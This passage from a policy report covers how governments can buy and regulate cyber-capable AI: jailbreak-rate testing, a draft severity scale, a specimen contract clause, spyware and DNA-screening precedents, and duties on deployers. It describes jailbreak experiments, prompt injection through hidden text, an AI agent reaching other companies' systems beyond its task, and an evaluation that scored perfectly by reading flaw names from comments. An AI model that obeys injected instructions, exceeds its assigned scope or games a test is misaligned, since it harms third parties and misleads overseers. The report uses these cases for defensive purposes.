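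The right to run assessments is the most useful of these. Zava notes that this right covers the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for the agency's users, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the means of testing it. An agency therefore doesn't have to settle for a demonstration on a separate copy. Under the June draft, the government could also keep its test questions secret so that sellers couldn't prepare for them.

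A right to test is useful only once someone has written the tests. The clause's list of subjects could also cause confusion. It lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", but in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objects that nobody can tell what that phrase means. "Safety" is similarly vague. One agency might check whether a chatbot insults people and another whether it writes ransomware, and both could report that they had assessed its safety.

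Some protections for government data could make misuse harder to detect. Developers look for stolen accounts partly by keeping and examining what customers send. Letson and colleagues report that the June draft required controls to prevent staff from viewing government data, and logs that tracked activity without capturing the data itself. Under those rules, a developer might have noticed a burst of requests from a stolen agency key, but not that they were for exploits. The final clause gives security and similar service providers access "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A developer could reasonably doubt whether a search for misuse qualifies, so an agency should state in the contract that it does. The agency should also decide how long to keep the evidence, because the contractor must permanently delete government data when the contract ends unless the agency directs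 otherwise in writing.

Purchasing terms can weaken safeguards. According to Letson and colleagues, GSA's March and June drafts prohibited models from refusing a task because of the seller's own discretionary policies, although the government couldn't use this ban to require retraining. But Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, say the June draft dropped the ban. Such a ban could have unintentionally let an agency argue that it was entitled to a model without a cyber classifier, because a seller can switch one off without retraining the model. Neither Will nor Zava mentions the ban in describing the final clause. Any government that copies the earlier wording should exempt safeguards against attacks on third parties.

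### Australia's questions for vendors

Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, advises organisations on buying AI. Its May 2026 guidance, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, sets out a principle called AI Secure by Demand. Suppliers are responsible for building security into their products from the outset, and customers should hold them to this by buying only products that meet that standard. The guidance is for security managers buying AI to defend their own organisations. It includes 38 questions for vendors, of which 22 are for sellers of AI and 16 are for sellers of security products that contain it.

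Many of the guidance's questions for vendors call for better evidence than an attestation. It advises buyers to ask which security outcomes the product measurably improves, and to request figures from operational use rather than marketing claims. Other questions cover how the vendor protects the AI from malicious input, whether an investigator could reconstruct its decisions after an incident, and which customer data the vendor reuses for training. The guidance warns that vendors' demonstrations are not enough, and tells organisations to test AI tools in their own environment before relying on them.

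Only a few of the questions relate to offensive misuse. They cover what monitoring exists to detect misuse or abnormal behaviour, what technical controls define where the AI cannot operate, and how a customer could restrict or disable its functions. None covers whether the product would help a user break into somebody else's network. This omission is reasonable in advice about defensive tools, but a ministry that copied the list for a public chatbot or a coding assistant would miss that risk.

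A vendor can also answer most of these questions with mere reassurances, so the question about monitoring would be more useful as a test. The ministry could have its own testers behave like attackers in 50 sessions, scattered among ordinary ones, and ask the vendor how many its monitoring flagged and how quickly. The ministry could then compare the result, such as 45 flagged within an hour, with those of other bidders. The vendor's answers would be binding only if the ministry wrote them into the contract, as GSA's clause does for the subjects it covers.

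### What a jailbreak rate leaves out

The obvious number for a purchaser to request, the share of attacks that get past a product's safeguards, can be very misleading, as the jailbreak experiment by Riegler and colleagues shows. The first AI grader scored each answer for how fully the model had engaged with the request, while the human reviewer counted only answers that gave specific, usable means of causing harm. The table compares their results with those of the three stricter graders for the 225 attempts on each model.

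| Share of attempts | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, according to the first AI grader | 40.0% (90) | 60.9% (137) |
| Harmful, according to the human reviewer | 0% (0) | 45.8% (103) |
| Harmful, according to two stricter AI graders that scored every answer | 11.6% and 4.9% | 42.7% and 44.0% |
| Harmful, according to a third stricter AI grader that declined to score some answers | 1.9% | 13.6% |

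A 30% limit on the first row would reject both models, even though the reviewer found that all 90 of Claude Sonnet 4's supposed failures were harmless. A 45% limit would pass Claude and fail GPT-4o, but partly by luck. Changing the limit can't correct the underlying error, which is that the measurement counts refusals as breaches.

The two figures in the first row aren't comparable because the models had different graders. Claude graded GPT-4o's answers, while GPT-4o graded Claude's and often marked refusals as successes. A purchaser comparing two bids should use the same grader for both and find out how often it is wrong about each product.

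Using a stricter grader helps, but stricter graders can still disagree about whether a product passes. With a limit of 10%, Claude Sonnet 4 would pass under two of them and fail under the other. The third grader, itself a Claude model, left 51 answers unscored because its content filter blocked them. Of these, 41 came from GPT-4o, and most of those were about explosives. When some of the most alarming answers go unscored, a product can look safer than it is.

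The result also depends on how hard the attackers try. The grader judged 33.3% of the attempts on GPT-4o successful in the first two of 15 rounds, and 73.3% by the last. A seller who stopped testing early could honestly report less than half the rate that a more persistent tester would find. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4 also rose, from 6.7% to 46.7%, though the reviewer considered none of its output harmful. Any success rate in a bid should therefore come with the number of attempts and the time and skill that went into them.

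Zero harmful answers in 225 attempts also cannot confidently rule out a true rate of 1%. If the attempts were independent and the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers would be (1 − p)^225, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.3%. To rule out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a harmful answer. The attempts in this experiment were not independent, since later rounds built on earlier ones, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The thieves who used one victim's cloud account made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, and at that volume even a very low rate would give them some harmful answers.

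The experiment has its own limits. Both models were out of date by the middle of 2026, so the figures don't describe products on sale now. The single reviewer read only the answers that the first grader had marked as successes, so the count leaves out any harmful answers among the rest. One of the three requests was for bomb instructions, which had nothing to do with computers. A harmful answer is also not the same as uplift, since many free models will write a phishing email.

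### Which part of the product did the work?

A ministry usually buys a product with a harness around the model, and in Riegler and colleagues' second experiment the harness accounted for nearly all of the system's performance. The full system found all nine planted flaws in about four minutes on a consumer laptop, while the same very small model without the hand-made parts never made the program crash.

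Conventional methods of searching code and feeding a program awkward inputs found seven of the nine flaws, and another part of the system had already found the one flaw credited to the model's own reading. A buyer who tested only the product would therefore have credited the model with an ability it didn't have. A buyer who tested only the model would have concluded that it was useless for finding flaws. For a government, this second mistake is more dangerous, because it could approve a harmless model and receive a capable attack tool built on it.

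A government should ask for test results for the product both with and without its harness, the software added around the model. Suppose a code-scanning product finds 60 of 100 planted flaws, but its model alone finds only 10. The government would then know that the score depends heavily on the harness, and that a rival product with the same model and a weaker harness may not score as well. It would also know that the old result no longer applies if the seller swaps in a stronger model. The question of who should have to assess a harness built after the sale falls under deployers' duties.

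The test software needs checking as well. An early version of Riegler and colleagues' system reported a perfect score because it was reading the names of the flaws from comments in the program's code. The researchers caught the error, but a seller with a contract at stake has less reason to look for one. The researchers recommend that buyers ask for evaluation code that can be audited. They also point out that any test gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because somebody with a better harness or more money may get more out of it. If a seller reports that its product cannot write a certain exploit, that means only that the seller's testers could not get it to do so.

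The researchers used one small program and had refined the harness against that program's nine flaws, so the contrast between the two set-ups is more reliable than the perfect score. The contrast doesn't show whether a much larger model would have succeeded without the hand-made parts, because the researchers never varied the model's size.

### Scoring severity and counting false alarms

A purchaser who knows that a product gave 20 harmful answers still doesn't know how much they would help an attacker. The draft scale that Anthropic is developing with its Project Glasswing partners, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, tries to measure that. Each level, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale uses four criteria:

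- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs expertise to tell the good answers from the bad.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
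- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A published one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work gets zero.

If the capability gain is zero, assessors stop scoring and rate the jailbreak 0. Otherwise they add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level, for example because the jailbreak has no quick fix or has exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

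In the June dispute over Fable 5, the scale would have given officials and Anthropic something specific to argue about. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same work, the capability gain would have been zero, and so would the overall rating, no matter how easily the jailbreak worked. Officials who disagreed could have named a task that Fable 5 completed and the weaker models did not.

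The zero rule is the scale's best feature for a purchaser, but also the easiest to abuse. A seller that scores its own product has an incentive to find some public tool that does roughly the same job to justify a zero. In the draft, Riegler and colleagues guard against this by requiring the public tool to match the result in an equivalent harness and without extra expert help. An independent tester should still make the comparison.

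The scale may also underrate a jailbreak that lets thousands of beginners run ordinary attacks, because its top score for capability gain goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. But novices may gain more from AI than experts do, and Britain's NCSC worried about faster and cheaper attacks that involved nothing new. The scale also rates one jailbreak at a time, so a buyer needs to know how many the testers found and how long each took to find.

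Severity scores measure only the harm a product might do, so a product that refused every request would score very well. But blocking more harmful requests can also mean blocking legitimate ones. Anthropic's description of Fable 5's classifiers sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual-use tasks such as writing exploits, low-risk dual-use tasks such as scanning public systems, and benign work such as debugging. The classifiers are meant to block the first two groups. Because they can't always tell the groups apart, Anthropic also has them block many low-risk requests and some benign ones that look similar. Anthropic calls this the safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

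A larger margin stops more attackers but frustrates more honest users, and how much that frustration matters depends on the buyer. A chatbot that refuses every question about network scanning will inconvenience almost nobody on a ministry's public website, but it could be nearly useless to the ministry's own security team. So a purchaser should ask what share of harmful requests get through and what share of legitimate requests the product refuses. The legitimate requests in the test should come from the work the purchaser's own staff will do.

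Requests can also move between groups over time. Anthropic treats finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other widely available models can easily find it, and as high-risk otherwise. A request that is high-risk when a ministry signs a contract could therefore be low-risk a year later, after a better free model has come out. A test set needs regular relabelling, or the product will keep refusing work that attackers can get done elsewhere.

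### A specimen clause

The following clause illustrates how a government might put these lessons into a contract. No government has adopted it, and the figures are invented.

1. This clause covers the product as the Buyer's users will receive it, including its model, tools, instructions and safeguards.
2. Before the Buyer puts the product into use, a tester independent of the Seller shall try to obtain help with the attack tasks in Annex A. The tester shall make at least 3,000 attempts and spend at least 200 hours of expert time. The Seller shall not see the test prompts in advance.
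3. Two qualified reviewers shall read every answer that an automated grader marks as successful, and a random sample of the rest. They shall count only answers that give specific, usable help, and shall record each decision.
4. For each answer they count, the tester shall attempt the same task with the best freely available model, using an equivalent harness and the same amount of time. The report shall identify the results that the free model could not match and rate their severity on the scale in Annex B.
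5. The report shall give separate results for the product and for its model alone. It shall also state what share of the legitimate tasks in Annex C the product refused.
6. The Seller shall repair every finding rated high or critical within 14 days, for all customers of the product. If only the model's developer can make the repair, the Seller shall notify the developer and block the weakness in its own product. The Buyer may suspend use until the repair is complete.
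7. The Seller shall give ten days' notice of any planned change to the model, harness or safeguards, and the tester shall repeat the affected tests. The Seller may make urgent security repairs at once.
8. The Seller shall notify the Buyer within 72 hours of learning that anyone has used the product, or the Buyer's account, to attack a third party. It shall preserve the relevant logs.

Paragraph 6 provides most of the protection against attackers outside the government, because it makes the seller repair the product for everyone. Sellers are also most likely to resist this paragraph, and a small firm that resells a large developer's model cannot promise to change that model. GSA faced a similar limit. When a third party retires a model, GSA's contractor only has to report this within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the replacement.

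A small seller might not be able to afford testing on this scale for a single contract. A central purchasing agency could commission one test for each version of a product and share the report with every interested ministry. It could also reserve the full test for products that the public can prompt directly or that can act on networks, and require much less testing for a tool that only sorts invoices.

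Under paragraph 4, a product can pass without becoming any safer if free models improve enough that the help it gives is no longer scarce. Some ministers would dislike this, but it is the right result for a test of uplift. A government may still not want a chatbot on its own website to write malware for visitors, even if they could get the same malware elsewhere, and it can add an absolute limit for that reason.

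The clause would suit AI on a ministry's website or a coding assistant for its programmers, but not a model for its own penetration testers, who need help with the tasks in Annex A. The contract for that model should specify who may use the account, which targets they may attack and who reads the logs.

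## Have purchasing rules restrained a dangerous technology before?

GSA's clause is only weeks old, so evidence on whether buyer rules work has to come from other technologies. Commercial spyware and synthetic DNA are reasonably close to AI, and the US government tried to influence the sellers of both through their customers. Private companies sell commercial spyware, mostly to governments, for breaking into phones and computers remotely. Manufacturers make synthetic DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Most customers are ordinary laboratories, but someone with enough skill could use certain sequences to build a pathogen.

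### The American test for spyware

Clingendael's *Curbing the proliferation of commercial spyware starts at the demand-side* argues for this approach in its title. The main American attempt is *Executive Order 14093* (Biden, 2023), which bars federal agencies from "operational use" of commercial spyware that poses either of two significant risks. Operational use means getting into a computer remotely, without the owner's consent, to take its contents, record through it or track its location. Agencies must judge the risks on credible information.

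| Risk | Facts that count against a product |
|---|---|
| To the security of the US government | Foreigners have used it to get into computers belonging to the government or its staff; the vendor keeps or uses customers' data without permission; the vendor has disclosed non-public government information; a foreign government or person that spies on the United States controls the vendor |
| Of improper use by foreigners | A foreign government or person has used it, or another of the vendor's products, to suppress journalists, activists or opponents, or to track an American without legal safeguards; the vendor supplies governments that the State Department's reports credibly link to systematic repression |

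The second row covers the vendor's whole business. Abuse of a product sold elsewhere counts against the vendor, even if the product it sells to the US government has not been abused. The agency must also consider whether the vendor knew or should have known of the risks, and whether it has removed them, for example by cancelling a customer's contract. A vendor that wants to sell to the US government therefore has a reason to drop its worst clients.

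Before buying, the agency reads a classified assessment of the spyware market from the Director of National Intelligence, asks the director for any other information about the product, and considers whether the vendor has controls that could identify and prevent misuse. If the agency wants to use the product, one of six officials must certify that it poses neither risk: the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Director of National Intelligence, or the head of the CIA or the NSA. Only the Attorney General may delegate this, and only to the Deputy Attorney General. The agency's head then explains the decision to the president's national security adviser and waits seven days, unless the adviser clears it sooner. The same six officials can waive a prohibition for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances if there is no feasible alternative, but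 must notify the president within 72 hours.

The order has large gaps. Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* (2023) points out that it doesn't address spyware the government makes itself, or purchases by state and local authorities. The order also defines commercial spyware as an "end-to-end software suite", so it probably doesn't cover a single exploit, or a general AI model that can write one. It might well cover a product that used such a model to enter phones and copy messages.

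### One contract under the order

The order's clearest known effect was on a $2 million contract. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed it in September 2024 with the American subsidiary of Paragon Solutions, an Israeli-founded company that makes a phone-hacking tool called Graphite. In October the government stopped work on the contract to check whether it complied with the order. According to Access Now, a digital rights group, this was one week after the contract became public. ICE had evidently signed before anyone settled whether the purchase was allowed, and a news story seems to have prompted the check.

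The pause lasted about ten months, until the Trump administration revived the contract in August 2025. The administration closed it out on 20 January 2026. NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security denied any current relationship with Paragon or the company that acquired it, but would not say whether ICE could still use Paragon's tools, for instance through a third party.

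ICE does use some vendor's spyware. In a letter to Congress dated 1 April, ICE (2026) stated that its acting head had approved a tool for use against foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers and had personally certified it under the order. But that duty belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who is one of the six officials and cannot delegate it. The Secretary may have signed a separate certification that the letter doesn't mention. If not, the department skipped the order's main safeguard while assuring Congress that it complied with every requirement.

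Outsiders cannot easily find out which. Agencies that buy spyware for operational use must report on it every year, but to the national security adviser, not to Congress or the public. In a July letter published by the Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC, 2026), Senator Gary Peters asked for ICE's reports and noted that staff had been waiting for a substantive answer since December. In August two other lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how federal law enforcement hacks Americans (Starks, 2026, *Lawmakers seek watchdog review of federal hacking of Americans*). The order remains formally in force, but nobody outside the executive branch can say how many products agencies have rejected under it, so it may have stopped purchases without the public knowing.

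### What hurt the spyware companies

Much of the pressure on vendors came from other measures. The best-known vendor is NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus. By the end of 2021, more than a year before the order, the Commerce Department had put NSO on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that makes it hard for American companies to do business with the firms on it. *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce*, published by her office, describes a severe financial decline after the listing but attributes no such effect to purchasing rules. The table separates the main events by cause, drawing partly on Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026).

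| Event | Main cause | Part played by the purchasing order |
|---|---|---|
| NSO's financial decline | Commerce's blacklist | None at first; later it may have made American sales harder |
| A court order against NSO hacking WhatsApp | A lawsuit by WhatsApp and its owner, Meta | None |
| Restrictions on people behind Intellexa, maker of Predator | Treasury sanctions in 2024 | None |
| Paragon's decision to drop Italian intelligence agencies in 2025 | A scandal over hacked journalists and activists | Possibly some, since the order rewards vendors that cancel such contracts |
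| The ten-month pause in ICE's Paragon contract | A review under the order, after publicity | Direct |

Sanctions and lawsuits have also had setbacks. A judge cut NSO's punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*), and NSO has appealed against the ban on targeting WhatsApp. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Bennet (2026), the Treasury took three people linked to Intellexa off its sanctions list on 30 December 2025, without briefing the Senate committee that had asked about the decision or giving it a justification. A Greek court convicted one of the three the following February.

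Investors did not abandon the industry either. An American private equity firm, AE Industrial Partners, bought Paragon in late 2024 and merged it with a cybersecurity company, REDLattice. In autumn 2025, NSO announced that American investors had acquired it, and appointed a former ambassador close to President Trump as its chairman. NSO has spent nearly $8 million lobbying in Washington since 2020. In a court filing, it called American use of Pegasus "reasonably foreseeable".

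NSO's efforts are some evidence that vendors value access to American customers, so a rule that consistently denied them that access might change how they behave. But a vendor can respond by dropping problematic clients or by waiting for a friendlier administration, and waiting is much more attractive when the rule is an executive order that the next president can revoke or apply loosely.

### The Pall Mall Process

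Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to get many governments to act on the market together. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) sets out what participating governments should do as regulators, users and customers. As customers, they should assess vendors' security and respect for human rights. They should also explore ways to exclude irresponsible vendors from government contracts, align purchasing controls between departments, and require vendors to know who their own suppliers and customers are. They should record who authorised each use of the tools and have an independent body review it.

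The code is voluntary, and its wording on purchasing is weak. A government can comply by having "explored opportunities" to debar vendors, even if it has debarred none. Twenty-seven countries have signed the code. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, reports that it has no mechanism for holding governments to their commitments, and that Israel and India, where important vendors are based, have not joined. The German researcher Alexandra Paulus told Panagiotopoulos that drafting the code had started new debates inside governments. Those debates are a gain, though hard to measure. The legal scholar Fionnuala Ní Aoláin fears that rules for responsible use make spyware seem normal and encourage more of it.

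On 11 November 2026, 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed a companion set of guidelines for companies. The guidelines call on vendors to vet customers, build in technical safeguards, and halt sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk, but they carry no penalties. Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that pressure to comply is supposed to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export. The company guidelines therefore depend on purchasing rules that the state code only invites governments to explore.

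Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre wants governments to attach binding conditions to their contracts. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center observed that countries are taking steps at home but have no clear, coherent way to track them (quoted in Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have acquired commercial hacking tools. Without a comparable earlier count of purchases from irresponsible vendors, nobody can tell whether the code has reduced demand.

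### Buying DNA only from suppliers that screen

DNA suppliers started screening orders before any government gave customers a reason to choose suppliers that screened. Several large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and check who is ordering, and the consortium estimates that they have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, so suppliers that screened still paid for it themselves and risked losing impatient customers to suppliers that didn't.

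In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) tried to remove that disadvantage with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had commissioned it, partly because AI might make dangerous biology easier. The framework worked through research money:

1. A federal agency that funds research makes the purchasing rule a condition of its grants and contracts.
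2. The laboratory buys synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines that make them, only from companies that attest that they follow the framework.
3. The supplier compares orders with sequences of concern, at first those from pathogens and toxins already under federal control.
4. When an order matches, the supplier checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it.
5. The supplier reports suspicious orders to the authorities, keeps records and protects its systems from hackers.

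This division of labour is clever because the laboratory only has to check that its supplier has made the required attestation, while the supplier does the harder work of judging whether a sequence is dangerous. Since the supplier screens orders from its other customers too, a condition on a university can also catch a criminal who has never had a grant. But a supplier that doesn't want federally funded customers can ignore the framework and sell to everyone else, including that criminal. The laboratory also relies on the supplier's attestation, which may be wrong.

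The rule barely had time to operate. OSTP had set 26 April 2025 as the start date for the purchasing requirement, and nine days later President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. His order called for screening that outsiders could verify, and under it grant holders who broke the rules could lose funding and be ineligible for up to five years. The administration's AI Action Plan in July also called for enforcement in place of voluntary attestation. These were sensible criticisms of the 2024 version, but the deadline for a replacement passed in August, and OSTP had not published one by the end of the year. The framework Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace had also included a stricter stage, planned for October 2026, in which suppliers would have checked shorter stretches of DNA and a wider range of harmful sequences.

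Several suppliers posted attestations in preparation for the 2025 start date, which is the clearest change attributable to the purchasing rule. This does not show that they caught more dangerous orders. Before the requirement was due to begin, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and a supplier may reasonably treat a plausible research organisation more leniently than a stranger. Even so, the result is poor, and consortium members were among those that shipped. The test provides a baseline for judging a purchasing rule, but it does not show what the rule would have achieved.

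In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. Developers of several screening tools then voluntarily improved them, and on average the tools flagged about 97% of the designs most likely to remain toxic. No purchasing rule required that work, but a good one could have ensured that every supplier installed the improved software, including those that would rather not pay for it.

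### Would the same approach work for AI?

AI differs from both products in ways that affect how much a buyer can achieve.

| | Spyware | Synthetic DNA | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Many vendors, brokers and resellers | Dozens, with most capacity in one consortium | Few at the frontier; many hosts, product builders and resellers |
| Government's share of demand | Very high, but divided among many governments | Large in academic research, through grants; smaller in industry | Small for the leading developers |
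| Copying | Possible, but repairs make exploits useless | Each order has to be manufactured, unless the buyer has a machine | Almost free for open weights; closed models stay with the seller |
| Trace of misuse | Often on the victim's device | In the supplier's records | In the developer's logs, if it keeps them |

The most capable closed models look like a good case for a buyer rule in one respect, because an agency needs to persuade only a few sellers. Those companies also can't easily dissolve and reappear under another name. The advantage disappears further down the supply chain, where a builder can buy from a reseller or switch to an open-weight model.

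The government's small share of demand is a more serious weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard required by a government contract annoys honest customers enough to cost a company 5% of its other sales. A spyware vendor that expects to earn $40 million from the government and $60 million elsewhere would lose $3 million by accepting the requirement and $40 million by refusing it. An AI developer that expects $2 million from the government and $98 million elsewhere would lose $4.9 million by accepting and $2 million by refusing, so it would turn the contract down or build a separate government version. This leaves out the value of official goodwill, which OpenAI evidently considered when it agreed to delay GPT-5.6.

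Governments can cover a larger share of purchases by buying together, as Pall Mall's members could, or by attaching the condition to money they give to others, as the DNA framework does. A rule for every university, hospital and utility that receives public funds would cover far more AI purchases than a rule for ministries. It would also impose paperwork on many organisations with no security staff, so a simple check that the supplier qualifies, like the one the DNA framework requires of laboratories, is a better model than the long investigation the spyware order requires.

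Copying matters most for attackers. Even spyware can leak, and a former senior official at the defence contractor L3Harris was sentenced this year for stealing and selling hacking tools developed for the government. But a stolen exploit loses much of its value once the software's maker repairs the flaw, whereas an open-weight model keeps working for anyone who has downloaded it and can be used to find new flaws. A closed model sold through an API is much more like DNA, because the seller handles every request and can screen it. The DNA rule is therefore the better precedent for closed models, though neither precedent helps much with open ones.

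The spyware order also depends on someone discovering abuse. WhatsApp found about 90 users whom Paragon's customers had targeted, and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed some of the cases. These findings gave agencies credible information to apply the test to. New facts can emerge years later. This month Polish prosecutors charged nine people in their inquiry into Pegasus, and the prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO had access to the data the spyware collected (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). NSO has rejected such claims for years. If it did have access without its customer's permission, that would count against it under the order's security test.

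Investigators can rarely tell from a victim's network which AI model the attacker used, so a purchaser would depend on developers to report misuse of their own products. A ban based on past misuse would therefore punish the developers that disclose the most. Anthropic published the cases of suspected Russian spies and of the activist who attacked political parties, while a company that kept no logs could truthfully say that it knew of no misuse. The ban would also exclude nearly every widely used model, since attackers have used Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. For AI, the more useful part of the spyware order is the provision on what the vendor did about the risk: whether it looked for abuse, cut off the customer responsible and can prove that it did.

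## What duties can be placed on organisations that deploy or build on these models?

Purchasing rules affect only companies that want to sell to a government, but a law can place duties on any organisation that runs a cyber-capable model or builds one into a product. Such a law would apply to a bank that uses a model to scan its own network, a contractor that tests the bank's network and the company that sells them both an AI scanner.

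Duties on deployers and builders can guard against three harms. An outsider may misuse the product, for instance by stealing a key or hiding instructions in material that the AI reads. An insider may use legitimate access to attack a target that nobody assigned. An AI agent may exceed its task even though nobody intended an attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI models under test reached other companies' systems.

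### Operating duties

Several of the duties below already appear in developers' access contracts. The table estimates how much each would do against each harm.

| Duty | Outsider misusing the product | Insider misusing access | Agent exceeding its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written authorisation for each target | Little, unless the product checks it | Yes, if someone else grants it | Yes, if it sets the agent's limits |
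| Limits on where the agent may connect | Yes, if the outsider has hijacked the agent | Only if the insider cannot change them | Yes |
| Short-lived credentials | Yes, by making a stolen one expire | Little, until the person leaves | Partly, since access ends with the job |
| Separate workspaces for sensitive access | Yes, since an ordinary key unlocks less | Partly, since fewer people have access | Partly, by keeping other clients' data out of reach |
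| Logs | Detection only | Detection and some deterrence | Detection only |
| Human approval before exploitation | Yes, if the outsider has hijacked the agent | Only if a second person approves | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Limits repetition | Limits repetition | Limits repetition |

A useful authorisation lists the network addresses, dates and permitted methods, and carries the system owner's signature. The contractor can then compare what its testers did with what the owner allowed. A signature doesn't prove ownership, so a dishonest client could authorise a test of a rival's website. Before scanning a site, a seller can ask the client to publish a code there, which only someone who controls the site can do. But the site's server may belong to a hosting company that hasn't agreed to any testing.

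The agent should also be able to connect only to the authorised addresses. A firewall outside the model has to enforce this limit, because an instruction in the prompt works only as long as the model follows it. If someone hides text in a program telling the agent to attack a hospital, the firewall blocks the connection even if the agent obeys. An insider who manages the firewall could add the hospital to the list of authorised addresses, so a different employee should control the list. A model that can break into hardened networks might also find a flaw in the firewall, so the operator needs a separate way to switch the agent off.

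Credentials can expire much sooner than the weekly limit Anthropic sets. If a thief copies a seven-day key at a random moment, it has three and a half days left on average. An eight-hour key has four hours left on average, which is less time than the fastest successful run on AISI's Zero Energy range took. Shorter expiry doesn't stop a thief who still controls the customer's machine and can copy the next key.

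Separate workspaces reduce the number of keys worth stealing. In an eight-person firm with three testers, only those three need a workspace with fewer safeguards. The firm should keep automated tools out of that workspace if they read text from outsiders. The AI vendor in Anthropic's misuse cases lacked that separation and had its keys stolen.

Human approval is the most direct protection against an agent that goes too far, but it is the easiest to turn into a formality. If an agent proposes 200 exploits in one night and each takes three minutes to review carefully, the full review would take ten hours, and a tired reviewer would probably start approving exploits unread. The bank could instead let the agent attack copies of its systems freely and require approval only for attacks on live systems. Approval also does little to stop insiders if testers can approve their own requests.

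Logs and reports help after something has gone wrong. To be reliable, a log must record the agent's commands and connections as well as its prompts, and neither the agent nor the tester should be able to edit it. It will also contain details of clients' unrepaired flaws, so it needs to be protected from theft. A report should go to the owner of the affected system, who can fix the flaw, and to the developer, who can look for the same misuse elsewhere.

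Just Security proposes similar duties for private companies that carry out cyber operations for the US government. The companies would keep tamper-proof logs, monitor the AI in real time, and be able to restrict it or shut it down. Senior officials would certify that each system was fit for use. Companies would face stricter reporting rules when an operation exceeded its scope, and the government would pass what it learned to congressional committees. These companies attack real targets on purpose, so the case for strict controls is stronger for them than for a bank scanning its own network.

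### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything but personal, non-professional activity. If a security company builds a scanner on a developer's model and sells the scanner to the bank, the developer is the model's provider, the security company is the scanner's provider, and the bank is the deployer.

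These titles carry few relevant duties unless the scanner counts as high-risk, which depends mainly on the field where people use it. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these fields. A scanner that looks for flaws in a bank's payment software probably belongs to none of them, however good its exploits are.

Even in those fields the duties have not started. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028. One of the postponed duties is to make high-risk systems robust against manipulation. Riegler and colleagues point out that the Act has no operational definition of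 "robust", so the delay gives regulators time to write one.

A company's role can change. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, another party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

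Suppose a water company buys the scanner and adapts it to shut down pumps automatically when it detects an intrusion. If that use counts as high-risk, the water company becomes the provider. The security company would then have to give the water company technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. The security company can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its scanner into a high-risk system.

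An attacker who turns the scanner on strangers' networks also changes its purpose, but this would have no such effect, because breaking into them is not one of the high-risk uses. Article 25 therefore helps a legitimate company that adapts a product for a sensitive field, but does almost nothing about offensive misuse.

### Duties on general-purpose models

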